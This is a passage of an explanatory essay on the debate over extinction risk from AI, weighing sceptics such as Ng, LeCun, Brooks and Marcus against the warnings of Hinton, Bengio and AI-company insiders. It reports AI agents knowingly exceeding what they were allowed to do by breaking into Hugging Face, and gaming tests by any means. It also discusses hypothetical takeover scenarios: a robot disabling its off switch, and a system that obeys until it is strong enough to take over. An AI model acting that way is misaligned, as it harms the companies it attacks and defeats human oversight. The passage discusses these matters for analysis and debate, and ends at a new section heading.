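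The ten years in the table's first row ended in March 2026 without a superintelligence, as all 80 Fellows had expected. The second row runs until 2041. If the AI Futures Project's forecasts are even roughly right, the six Fellows who chose that row will have been right and the other 74 wrong.

### One in ten million

Ng later put a number on the risk. In December 2023 he took part in a US Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios", and in his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* he estimated the chance that AI would take over and cause human extinction within 100 years. He broke the scenario into steps and multiplied their probabilities:

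| Step | Ng's estimate |
|---|---|
| A leading AI system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity | Less than 1 in 1,000 |
| Other leading AI systems fail to notice and stop it | Less than 1 in 100 |
| It gains the ability to kill everyone | Less than 1 in 100 |
| All three | 1 in 10 million |

Ng calculated that, at that rate, humanity could expect to last about a billion years before AI killed it. He presented the calculation as an illustration and admitted that some of his assumptions were debatable, but he believed the risk was "vanishingly small". He thought other people's estimates were higher because, as psychologists have found, people overestimate the probability of a disaster they can picture vividly, such as a tsunami hitting California.

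Breaking the scenario into steps is a good method because it lets other people see where they disagree. The problem is the multiplication, which requires the probability of each step *given that the earlier ones have happened*. If one leading system had gone wrong, its rivals might well have the same fault, because companies train their models in similar ways. A system clever enough to escape notice would also be better than most at getting weapons. Putting the first step at 1 in 20 and each of the others at 1 in 4 gives 1 in 320, about 31,000 times Ng's figure. Nobody has measured any of these inputs, so neither answer deserves much trust.

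The Hugging Face incident bears on Ng's first two steps. He rated the first as unlikely because AI systems already knew that people wanted them to obey the law and avoid harm. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents evidently knew what they were allowed to do but did something else. The second step depends on other AI systems raising the alarm, but hundreds of agents joined in the intrusion. None of them was trying to kill anyone, though, and because they all came from one company, the incident doesn't show how a rival's systems would have behaved.

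Ng's scenario also covers only a system whose goal involves killing everyone. It leaves out a takeover that people survive, and one that kills them as a side effect.

Malo Bourgon, the head of MIRI, argued the opposite at the same forum. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023), he said that people could not manage general AI systems with "the same playbook we've used for the last fifty years". Ng had not changed his mind by September 2026, when he told Bloomberg TV that warnings of extinction were "much more science fiction than science", as Constantin reported.

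### No will of its own

In the same statement to the Senate, Ng compared AI models to electric motors. A 100-horsepower motor can drive a car or an armed drone, and governments sensibly regulate the drone and leave the motor alone. But a motor can't choose what it powers, so the comparison works only as long as people decide what the AI is for.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He argued that a malevolent machine would need intentions of its own and a deep understanding of people. The Roomba was perhaps the most independent robot in the world, but it had no concept of people and responded to a person in its path as it would to a table leg.

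Brooks did not expect faster computers to change this. Aircraft had been flying for over a century before engineers got one to land on a branch as a bird does, and they did it by working out the equations, not by adding computing power. He guessed that with spectacular luck, AI might have the intentions of a lizard within 30 years.

Etzioni made a related argument the same year. He wrote that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with autonomy. A chess program, for example, can beat the world champion without having any desire to play.

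MIRI replied that Brooks had confused today's AI with AGI, a serious risk with an imminent one, and dangerous decisions with ill will. It agreed with him that computing power alone would not produce AGI. But Brooks had cited a study of 95 old predictions about human-level AI to show that everybody was guessing, and then confidently guessed that it was centuries away. Kaj Sotala, who co-wrote the study, pointed out this inconsistency in a comment on the essay. MIRI compared Brooks to someone in 1850 who had watched every attempt to build an aeroplane fail. Such a person had good reason to doubt that one would fly soon, but not to be sure that it would take centuries.

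MIRI responded to the point about ill will by quoting Russell, who was concerned about a machine's ability to make good decisions in pursuit of a badly specified goal. If the result depends on many variables and the goal mentions only some of them, the machine will often push the others to extremes. For example, a program might divide 100 units of river water between irrigation and fish, with the goal of maximising the harvest. As long as each extra unit adds something to the harvest, however little, the program will give the fields all 100 units and the fish none, without any ill will toward the fish. Its owner could add a term for the fish, but would have to do the same for everything else that anyone cares about.

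Some people on Russell's side admitted that Etzioni had a point. In the online discussion *Etzioni: AI will empower us, not exterminate us*, one commenter said that people worried about AI had never rigorously shown that general intelligence brings autonomy with it.

They may not need to, because companies now add the autonomy on purpose. Customers pay for agents that can finish a job without asking permission at every step. Brooks also wrote that nobody was really trying to connect a program with broad knowledge of the world to a robot, but several companies have since done that with language models. Jerry Kaplan, who in 1979 earned one of the first doctorates in AI, is as scornful as Brooks of the idea that machines will come alive and rise up. But in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), he compares a chatbot to a dog that can bark but not bite, and calls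 agents "another matter".

Geoffrey Hinton thinks an AI system can be dangerous when pursuing a goal that people gave it, which would not require a will in Brooks's sense. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports his view that a system will mainly try to achieve the goal it is given, and that it may work out subgoals for which it would be better to get rid of people.

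Etzioni's distinction between intelligence and autonomy is still useful as a design proposal. If a system can be intelligent without being autonomous, a company could build a superintelligence that only answers questions. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for assuming, with hardly any argument, that nobody can do this soon. If Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong, there is a much safer way to build superintelligence, though a competitor could still make more money by selling agents.

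### Ordinary engineering

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. He is the only one of the three who isn't deeply worried. In June 2023, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). He told the BBC that people who expected a takeover were projecting human nature onto machines (reported by Digital Trends). He also suggested building a system smarter than a house cat before worrying about superintelligence (Digital Watch, *AI pioneer says concerns over AI are exaggerated*).

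LeCun mainly argues that engineers will make AI safe in the same way they make other machines safe. He defended this view in a public exchange with Russell on Facebook in 2019. Russell imagined giving his coffee-fetching robot a button that disables anyone who might switch it off. If the robot had a 1 per cent chance of being switched off, it would succeed 99 times in 100 without pressing the button and every time if it pressed it, so it would press the button. LeCun replied that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build a very powerful machine without safeguards in its goal.

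LeCun is right in this small example. If the coffee is worth 1 point, any penalty above 0.01 points for pressing the button is enough to stop the robot from pressing it. The disagreement is about larger cases, where designers would have to think of every action that needs a penalty in advance, including ones that only the machine could discover.

In October 2026 LeCun applied the same reasoning to the Hugging Face incident. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The "zero concerns" in the headline referred to the recent incidents with rogue agents, which he called "totally preventable". In his view, the agents had done exactly what they were asked to do, but their test environments were leaky and badly designed. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, also held OpenAI's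 management responsible.

Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning at the University of California, Berkeley, has a similar opinion. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), he blames bad engineering and says that chemical engineers would never have let explosions happen just to see how bad they could get.

LeCun is right about the test environments, but nobody had asked the agents to attack a real company. He could reply that they were doing what training had rewarded, passing the test by any means that worked, but that is very close to what AI safety researchers mean by misalignment.

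He told Forlini that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, which also makes his confidence harder to share. If AI's safety depends on careful engineering and the leading companies are not careful, there is reason to worry about what they will build next. An OpenAI safety researcher had named the same weakness that week as a main reason AI might do "great harm to the world".

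LeCun also argued, at a meeting in Seoul on 12 October, that developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft if suitable safety standards are in place (Park 2026, reporting for the Korean news site iNews24). That condition is important because aviation authorities have to approve a new airliner before it carries passengers, but no comparable authority approved OpenAI's tests.

He also said that AI improves gradually, in one field after another, so a superhuman system cannot suddenly appear and rule humanity. Gradual progress helps if each failure is visible and people have time to correct it. But a gradual rise in ability can produce a sudden change in behaviour, because a system whose goal is to take over may obey until it is strong enough to succeed.

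LeCun's claim that *present* systems are not clever enough to control humanity is much easier to accept. METR, which worries far more than he does, also judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models to be low.

### Whether AI can keep improving itself

The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman was impressed when OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, with as many as 10,000 agents working together. But in an essay a month later, in October 2026, he denied that such feats bring an intelligence explosion any closer.

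Klainerman distinguishes several things that people call self-improvement. AlphaZero became better at chess and Go by playing against itself, but within a framework that people had designed. The Darwin Gödel Machine goes further. It repeatedly rewrites its own programming software and tests the changes, and some of these changes make it better at making later ones. AlphaEvolve has improved algorithms used to train the language model it runs on. He thinks none of them comes close to a process that keeps accelerating without people.

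Klainerman compares self-improving AI with self-replicating life, which chemists have tried for seventy years to make from ordinary chemicals. They can produce many of the components, but the components don't sustain one another, and a reaction that works alone may fail when another compound is present. John Sutherland, one of the more optimistic researchers in the field, wrote in 2017 that they were "not yet close". Klainerman argues that AI would have to do something harder, because nature offers no example of a system that continually improves its own ability to improve.

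The comparison helps explain the difference between parts and a working whole, but chemists have no artificial cell to start from, while AI research is already a working process in which people produce better AI. Companies are handing the steps of that process over to machines one by one, and METR's estimate of Anthropic's recent acceleration suggests that this speeds up the research. The estimate doesn't refute Klainerman, since people were still directing the work.

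But a takeover doesn't depend on removing them completely. Suppose people must still do 5 per cent of the work at their old speed, while AI does the other 95 per cent almost instantly. Research then runs nearly 20 times as fast, and a decade of progress takes about six months. The human share would still set a limit, so Klainerman would be right that nothing had exploded, but governments would have very little time to react.

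He also doubts that training could ever lead a machine to a truly new idea. Developers train AI by scoring its output, and he asks what score could have led to the discovery of calculus or the theory of evolution. One answer is that natural selection only favoured people who left surviving children, yet some of their descendants discovered calculus. So a crude score can produce an inventive mind, though natural selection took billions of years to do it.

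Mathematicians may soon be able to settle this part of the dispute. In July 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, predicted that within a few years AI would be superhuman at mathematics, and would propose new conjectures and definitions as well as proofs. Klainerman calls the prediction irresponsible. His argument will lose its main support if AI produces a theory that mathematicians adopt because it explains things, as they adopted Galois's theory of equations, but it will look more convincing if AI produces only proofs.

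### From takeover to extinction

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, distrusts AI companies. He expects AI to cause deaths and wants more regulation, according to *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026). But in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he argues that the warnings of extinction leave out a step.

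Marcus doubts that machines will soon want to take over, though he expects them to become superintelligent eventually. Even if both happened and nobody could unplug the machines, he argues, someone would still have to explain how a motive and great intelligence lead to the death of every human being. He has never seen a sophisticated answer. He thinks the people who give these warnings underrate humanity and know nothing about how wars work. He took Yudkowsky and Soares's book more seriously than some reviewers did, but found its account of how humanity would go extinct weak.

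Nate Soares replies that there may not be a war. He told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AI systems use the world's resources for their own ends and don't care about people, people tend to die as a side effect.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think it is unreasonable to demand details of how an AI would defeat humanity. A beginner who plays chess against the best program can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will do it. This is a fair reply about who would win, but it means that no gap in their story could ever count against it. Losing to a chess program also doesn't kill the player, so the analogy doesn't show what an AI would do after winning.

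Killing everyone would be hard even for a capable enemy. More than eight billion people are spread across every continent, and Ng thought an AI would probably have to make the whole planet uninhabitable. Marcus is therefore right that extinction has less support than takeover, but a takeover that people survived could still be an existential catastrophe. His title also covers only the years before 2030, so people can agree with it and still fear the 2030s.

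### Politicians and executives

Politicians and company heads have mostly repeated the researchers' objections. In 2016 President Barack Obama told *Wired* that he had advised his national security team not to worry much yet about machines taking over the world, and to worry more about hostile people using AI to break into computer systems. Those priorities were sensible at the time, but a decade later AI systems themselves broke into Hugging Face.

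Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, said in a live broadcast in July 2017 that people who talked up doomsday scenarios were "pretty irresponsible". Elon Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited, but neither man gave an argument. Jensen Huang of Nvidia was still reassuring people in September 2026, when the BBC played his comments alongside Senator Bernie Sanders's claim that AI was more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Marcus, a guest on the programme, rejected both views in *Sam Altman says trust me*.

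President Donald Trump changed his position within weeks. On 14 September 2026, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. On 4 October he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence. Reuters reported in early November that he didn't mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. But later that month he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. Trump seems to have accepted that AI needs some restraint, but not that much of it should be required by law.

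### People who changed their minds

Hinton is the best-known person to have changed his mind about the danger. He once thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but after seeing the new language models he decided they could come sooner. When CBS asked him whether AI might wipe out humanity, he said it was "not inconceivable". He left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI.

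Jordan says no step of Hinton's argument is credible. As he summarises it, Hinton believes that scientists have worked out how the brain learns and can reproduce it in silicon, that they can then make as many copies as they like, and that the copies will pool what they learn and improve exponentially. Jordan is too harsh about the copies, because AI companies already run thousands of copies of one model and combine what they learn during training. He has a better case against the first and last steps, because nobody fully understands how the brain learns and pooled learning might bring diminishing gains.

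Bengio changed his mind at about the same time. In 2023 he still thought that existing systems were nowhere near posing an existential risk, but that more advanced ones might be catastrophic. He was struck by the speed of progress. In *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), prepared for the same Senate forum as Ng's, he recalled that the most advanced model of 2019 could not reliably count to ten. By October 2025 he was warning that machines with "preservation goals" of their own could bring humanity closer to extinction within ten years (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*).

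In January 2026 Bengio told Fortune that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year, because research at LawZero, the non-profit he had founded, pointed to a technical solution to the biggest risks. He still disagrees with LeCun, who expects ordinary engineering to be enough. Bengio thinks the problem is real and that researchers may be able to solve it.

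## The warnings of September 2026, and the charges of marketing and distraction

For years AI researchers exchanged estimates of p(doom) without most people knowing. In September 2026 the estimates became a mass public concern within days of a single resignation. Some critics replied that such warnings are a way of selling AI. Others complained that they distract from the harm AI already does.

### The forerunners of 2023

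Critics had already made both complaints in 2023, about two public appeals. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, recalls the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, from March 2023. Its signers, who included Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, warned of "profound risks to society and humanity". They called for an immediate halt of at least six months to the training of more powerful systems, but no leading company stopped.

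In May 2023, company heads Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined hundreds of others in signing a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* points out that nobody forced them to sign. But the statement gave no probability of extinction and made no demands, so signing it committed them to very little.

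### Coxon's post and Hubinger's reply

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, aged 27, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic and leaving the industry. He had spent about three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him and two colleagues who replied.

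*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure of the race, though he did not call it fake. Researchers who see the danger carry on because they expect a rival to go faster if they stop, and he thought private companies should not make that decision alone. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead, but he expected the pressure to make companies cut corners. He told Euronews (2026) that the answer might have to include a temporary ban on making models more capable.

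Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, he also stressed that the risk from current models was low. He feared a superintelligence that might emerge once AI systems help build their own successors.

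Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added in a personal capacity that the more senior employees were generally the more worried ones.

Coxon's post had over 115 million views on 9 September and over 150 million a day later, and Hubinger's reply had 37 million. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar complaint, his post drew 6.1 million, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Mrinank Sharma's departure from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million in two days. (X counts a view each time it shows someone a post, so 150 million views means fewer than 150 million people.)

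The argument was not new, so Lichtenberg looks to the audience for an explanation. Most Americans had turned against new data centres in February and March 2026, and by September many of Coxon's readers already disliked the industry. Lichtenberg also suggests an "availability cascade", a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein for what happens when people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, then repeat it, so that others hear it more often. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against the argument.

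News from inside the companies had also prepared people. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies began signing an open letter to ask the American government for tools to pace AI development deliberately. About 1,400 had signed by September. On 2 September Altman told Axios (2026) that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody". Four days later OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution about AI systems that improve themselves.

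### How companies and politicians responded

Anthropic replied that it had always been open about the benefits and the "unprecedented risks" of AI, and that its safeguards were among the strongest in the industry. It also said it would welcome a lawful and verifiable way for companies to coordinate the pace of their releases. OpenAI endorsed mandatory national safety requirements, as Rozen reported for Reuters.

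Politicians in both American parties took the warning seriously. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". On 3 September, before Coxon wrote anything, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence. Sanders now had a better argument for it, as Common Dreams reported, because even the people who build AI admit it might endanger humanity's future. In Britain, the former Treasury minister Darren Jones called for a treaty. He noted that some people feared the end of humanity and others suspected marketing hype, but thought governments should step in either way.

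Others rejected the warning. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called it a "doom loop" and trusted the free market and cooperation with government to reduce the dangers. President Trump called the danger a hoax in posts on 14 September and blamed a "SICK conspiracy" against AI, according to AP's *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ claims ‘conspiracy’ against AI, data centers* (2026). He also said he was a sufficient guardrail himself (ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026)).

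### What a 10 per cent chance means

Hubinger's figure is a degree of belief. He thinks there is about a one in ten chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years. He did not calculate this from past outcomes, because no past civilisation has built superintelligence. The estimate is his own, and Anthropic has not adopted it as a finding.

A 10 per cent risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1 per cent a year. If the yearly risk is *h*, the chance of surviving all ten years is (1 − *h*)¹⁰. Setting that equal to 0.9 gives *h* = 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or 1.05 per cent.

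People naturally hear such a number as a safety record. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes an imaginary Boeing head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing doesn't know how to make it safe. If one flight in a hundred crashed, someone who flew once a year would have about a 10 per cent chance of being in a crash over a decade, and no regulator would let the airline operate. Aviation authorities expect any single system failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

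Aircraft figures are based on millions of flights and on parts that engineers can test until they break, so one more flight changes them little. Hubinger's estimate could change suddenly. If, for example, he thought there was a 50 per cent chance of superintelligence within ten years and a 20 per cent chance that it would then kill everyone, his estimate would be 10 per cent. It would double to 20 per cent if someone built a superintelligence next year, and fall almost to zero if he learned that nobody could build one before 2040. A steady risk of 1 per cent a year is therefore a poor description of what he fears, since he thinks the danger from today's models is low.

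Among researchers, according to Axios, "10 per cent" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People choose this round number when they can't rule something out but don't expect it either. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10 per cent was not an unreasonable estimate, and he has elsewhere said 10 to 20 per cent. Amodei's 25 per cent is often quoted beside these figures, but he was estimating the chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction.

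The passenger's reaction still makes sense, because the true figure could as easily be higher as lower. Unlike people exposed to the risks of AI, passengers can also refuse to board. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public should assess such risks, argues that the larger the possible disaster, the smaller the probability at which people should take it seriously. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people has the same expected toll as the certain death of eight million. With Andrew Ng's estimate of one in ten million over a century, the expected toll is 800. Most of the disagreement about whether to act is therefore about the probability, which nobody can measure.

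### Whether the warnings are marketing

Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argues that a warning can be both alarmist and an advertisement, without accusing anybody of lying. He says companies that hope for trillion-dollar valuations need investors to believe they own the most powerful technology in history, and warning that it could kill everyone makes it sound that powerful. He adds that an AI capable of wiping out civilisation could surely handle some work emails. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), similarly thinks that insiders who warn of extinction are also telling people that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment.

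Marcus blames the people who issue these warnings for the effect, not their motives. He accepts that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe what they say, but he thinks a decade of such talk has made the companies richer and more powerful, because venture capitalists "toss in billions more" each time. In an earlier essay, *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he called this the campaign's biggest consequence.

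Marcus may be right, but he does not compare what investors did with what they would have done without talk of extinction. Over the same decade, AI models learned to write software and hundreds of millions of people started using them, which would have attracted money anyway. A company can also advertise the power of its product by promising something pleasant, such as a cure for cancer.

Several facts count against a deliberate stunt. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares in it would have vested, so he gained nothing from a higher valuation, as he told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). He still holds shares in OpenAI, which he criticised just as harshly. Hubinger not only called the technology powerful but also said his employer did not know how to control what it was trying to build, weeks before it hoped to sell shares to the public at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion.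 Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, notes that both companies must disclose their risks to investors before they list, perhaps including existential ones.

The posts also caused Anthropic trouble in Washington, where David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, wanted the share sale paused until someone had investigated Coxon's claims. Anthropic still went ahead with its filing on 26 October. The Pentagon's decision to move about 90 per cent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic followed a separate dispute over military use and was not a result of the warnings.

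If fear sold AI, others who sell it would presumably spread fear too. Jensen Huang, whose company makes the chips that nearly every AI developer buys, has as much to gain from excitement about AI as anyone. But on 18 September he said there was zero chance that the world would end in 2030 and called the scare irresponsible, according to the Chinese newspaper Global Times.

Yann LeCun told Forlini that Altman's and Amodei's talk of AI killing everyone was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". He thought Amodei was sincere but "deluded". Fortune (2026) reported that in May he had advised people not to listen to company heads, who he said stand to gain from making their products sound powerful. He was talking mostly about jobs then, which helps explain why the two remarks seem to conflict. Predictions that AI will replace half the office suggest to employers that the product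 works, so they are better marketing than warnings that it may kill people.

LeCun blames effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and has long taken extinction by AI seriously. He calls its followers in AI companies paranoid. He and Forlini both mention signs of real distress. The Financial Times had reported that staff at several AI companies and at the UK AI Security Institute had sought counselling or taken time off because they feared what their work might do. Such distress would be unlikely if the warnings were only marketing.

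LeCun's complaint does point to a weakness in the warnings. Anthropic has long presented itself as the company most concerned with safety, so it attracts people who already worry about extinction. Agreement among its researchers therefore supports the warnings less than agreement among independent researchers would.

People without shares in any AI company have given similar warnings. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked that week for "cast-iron guarantees" about the safety of AI before it is too late (Fortune (2026)). Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely. David Krueger, a safety researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the idea of a corporate stunt was "demonstrably false", because the concern is decades older than OpenAI or Anthropic. He also conceded that company heads may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product (openparliament.ca). He is right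 about the history, since I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965. But companies can still use an old idea for marketing, and Türk has no special knowledge of AI, so his alarm shows only that people can be alarmed without a financial motive.

Motive would matter less if outsiders could check the evidence. An argument about instrumental convergence can be judged on its premises, whoever makes it. But Coxon was reporting what colleagues believed after seeing unreleased models, so readers could only decide whether to trust him. Fortune (2026) complained that he left the most essential question unanswered. Axios said it would be reckless to ignore the insiders, but admitted that nobody could validate such vague warnings. Marcus sensibly argues that Coxon was in a good position to say what people at the two companies think, but that three years of working on pretraining gave him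 no special knowledge of how eight billion people might die.

### Whether the warnings are a bid for helpful rules

Ng has been more specific, telling the Senate forum in December 2023 that large companies were stoking fear to get rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. Constantin reports that in September 2026 Ng said the industry had stoked fear earlier in the boom to win publicity and shape regulation, and was doing it again. LeCun had accused Anthropic of the same thing when it published an account of a cyberattack carried out largely by AI and a senator called for tougher laws. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, he thought the aim was rules that would shut out open models, which anyone can download and run.

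The economics behind the accusation are sound. If safety tests and paperwork cost every developer $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue pays 0.1 per cent of it, while one with $20 million pays half. Trump, evidently puzzled for other reasons, asked why AI bosses would ever want regulation (Stan (2026), in *“I am the Hoax Buster,” Trump says of AI safety fears*). Ng's theory is one answer. Another is that each company wants to slow down but will do so only if its rivals must too.

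The rules that the companies support help distinguish between the two answers. A rule that exempts small developers leaves the market open to new competitors. A ban on superintelligence would prohibit what OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to build. Ng's suspicion fits Anthropic's proposal for a joint pace of releases better, because an agreement among the leading companies to hold back products could resemble a cartel. This is presumably why Anthropic specified that the agreement must be lawful. Ng and LeCun also have interests of their own, since strict rules could burden the AI start-ups Ng invests in and the new AI company LeCun runs.

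The posts do not look like part of a plan. Constantin writes that The Next Web's reporters found that people were copying one another rather than coordinating. Within days, tech workers were posting joke resignations in the same format, replacing the line about extinction with absurd ones.

### Whether extinction talk is a distraction

In a 2017 talk at Stanford, as summarised by Lynch (2017), Ng said that hype about evil AI was being used to whitewash a much more serious problem, the displacement of workers. He said AI would compete directly with many people for their jobs, and he wanted Silicon Valley to own up to that. Nine years later his example is less convincing, because Amodei is among the most outspoken people on both extinction and lost jobs. In Amodei's case at least, one warning has not served to hide the other.

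AI ethics researchers worried about a wider range of harms. Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues answered the pause letter within days. They objected that its signers worried about imaginary future minds and ignored what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking other people's data, flooding the world with synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna repeated the argument in Scientific American that year, and the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* quotes the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, who compared the signers of the extinction statement to a man in a brawl shouting "hold me back!"

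The charge of distraction combines two claims. One is that present harms deserve more attention than they get, which can be true whatever anyone says about extinction. The other is that talk of extinction reduces the attention those harms get, which researchers can test.

#### The experiments of Hoes and Gilardi

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in February, May and June 2024. All were Americans apart from 1,500 Britons in the May study. The researchers, political scientists at the University of Zurich, randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, about either AI as a threat to human existence, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. The fourth, a control group, read nothing.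 The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

Afterwards people rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely each was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The headlines about extinction did raise fear of extinction. Ratings of AI's capability to cause it went up by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. If extinction talk distracts people, their ratings of *immediate* harms should have fallen at the same time:

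| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Study | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1–5 | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 1–5 | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 1–10 | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 1–10 | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 1–10 | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 1–10 | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 1–10 | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

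The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they were testing many hypotheses, which makes it likely that a few results will look significant by chance. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

Six of the seven changes are in the opposite direction from a distracting effect, and the only one that is clearly statistically significant is a small rise in concern. The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in May, which is too close to the significance threshold to dismiss. The larger June study did not reproduce it. That study's unadjusted P-value of 0.45 implies that its result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A small distracting effect is therefore still possible, but a big one is unlikely. People in every group also thought immediate harms were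 more likely than extinction.

The experiments have limits. Reading five headlines once is very different from reading about extinction every day for a month. The participants came from Prolific, an opt-in panel, and gave their ratings right after reading. They had all lived through the coverage of 2023, so even the control group had probably already encountered the idea of extinction from AI. Participants could also rate every harm highly, because raising one rating didn't require lowering another. Emma Hoes stated the conclusion cautiously in SciTechDaily's *Today’s AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025), saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

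#### Money, news and laws

People can worry about two things at once, but a newspaper has limited space on its front page. If an editor replaces a story about biased hiring software with one about extinction, readers never see the first story. An experiment that shows every participant the same number of headlines can't detect that loss. Measuring it would require counting stories about present harms before and after 8 September.

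Whether warnings of extinction divert money from other AI work depends on how donors would otherwise have spent it. Marcus guesses that people who warn of extinction have raised close to a billion dollars. If a donor would otherwise have paid for audits of hiring software, those audits have lost funding. But many of these donors are effective altruists and might have bought malaria nets instead.

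The events of September suggest that the two kinds of concern can also strengthen each other. Axios observes that Americans were souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream topic, and Lichtenberg thinks this resentment gave Coxon his audience. Polling later that month found hardly any change in the share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life.

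The charge of distraction is most plausible in lawmaking, where time is short. European legislators put loss of control and more ordinary dangers in the same list, but the US Congress may get only one chance to act on AI. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that people close to the negotiations thought a bill from Senators Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune was the only one that could pass before 2027. Cruz has described its subject as "catastrophic risks". If it passes and leaves out biased software and lost jobs, the people affected by those harms may wait years for another bill. Blaming the extinction warnings for that delay would require showing that Congress would otherwise have passed a law to help them, which it had not done in the years when few politicians talked about extinction.

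## What researchers say when they are asked, and how it compares with the public

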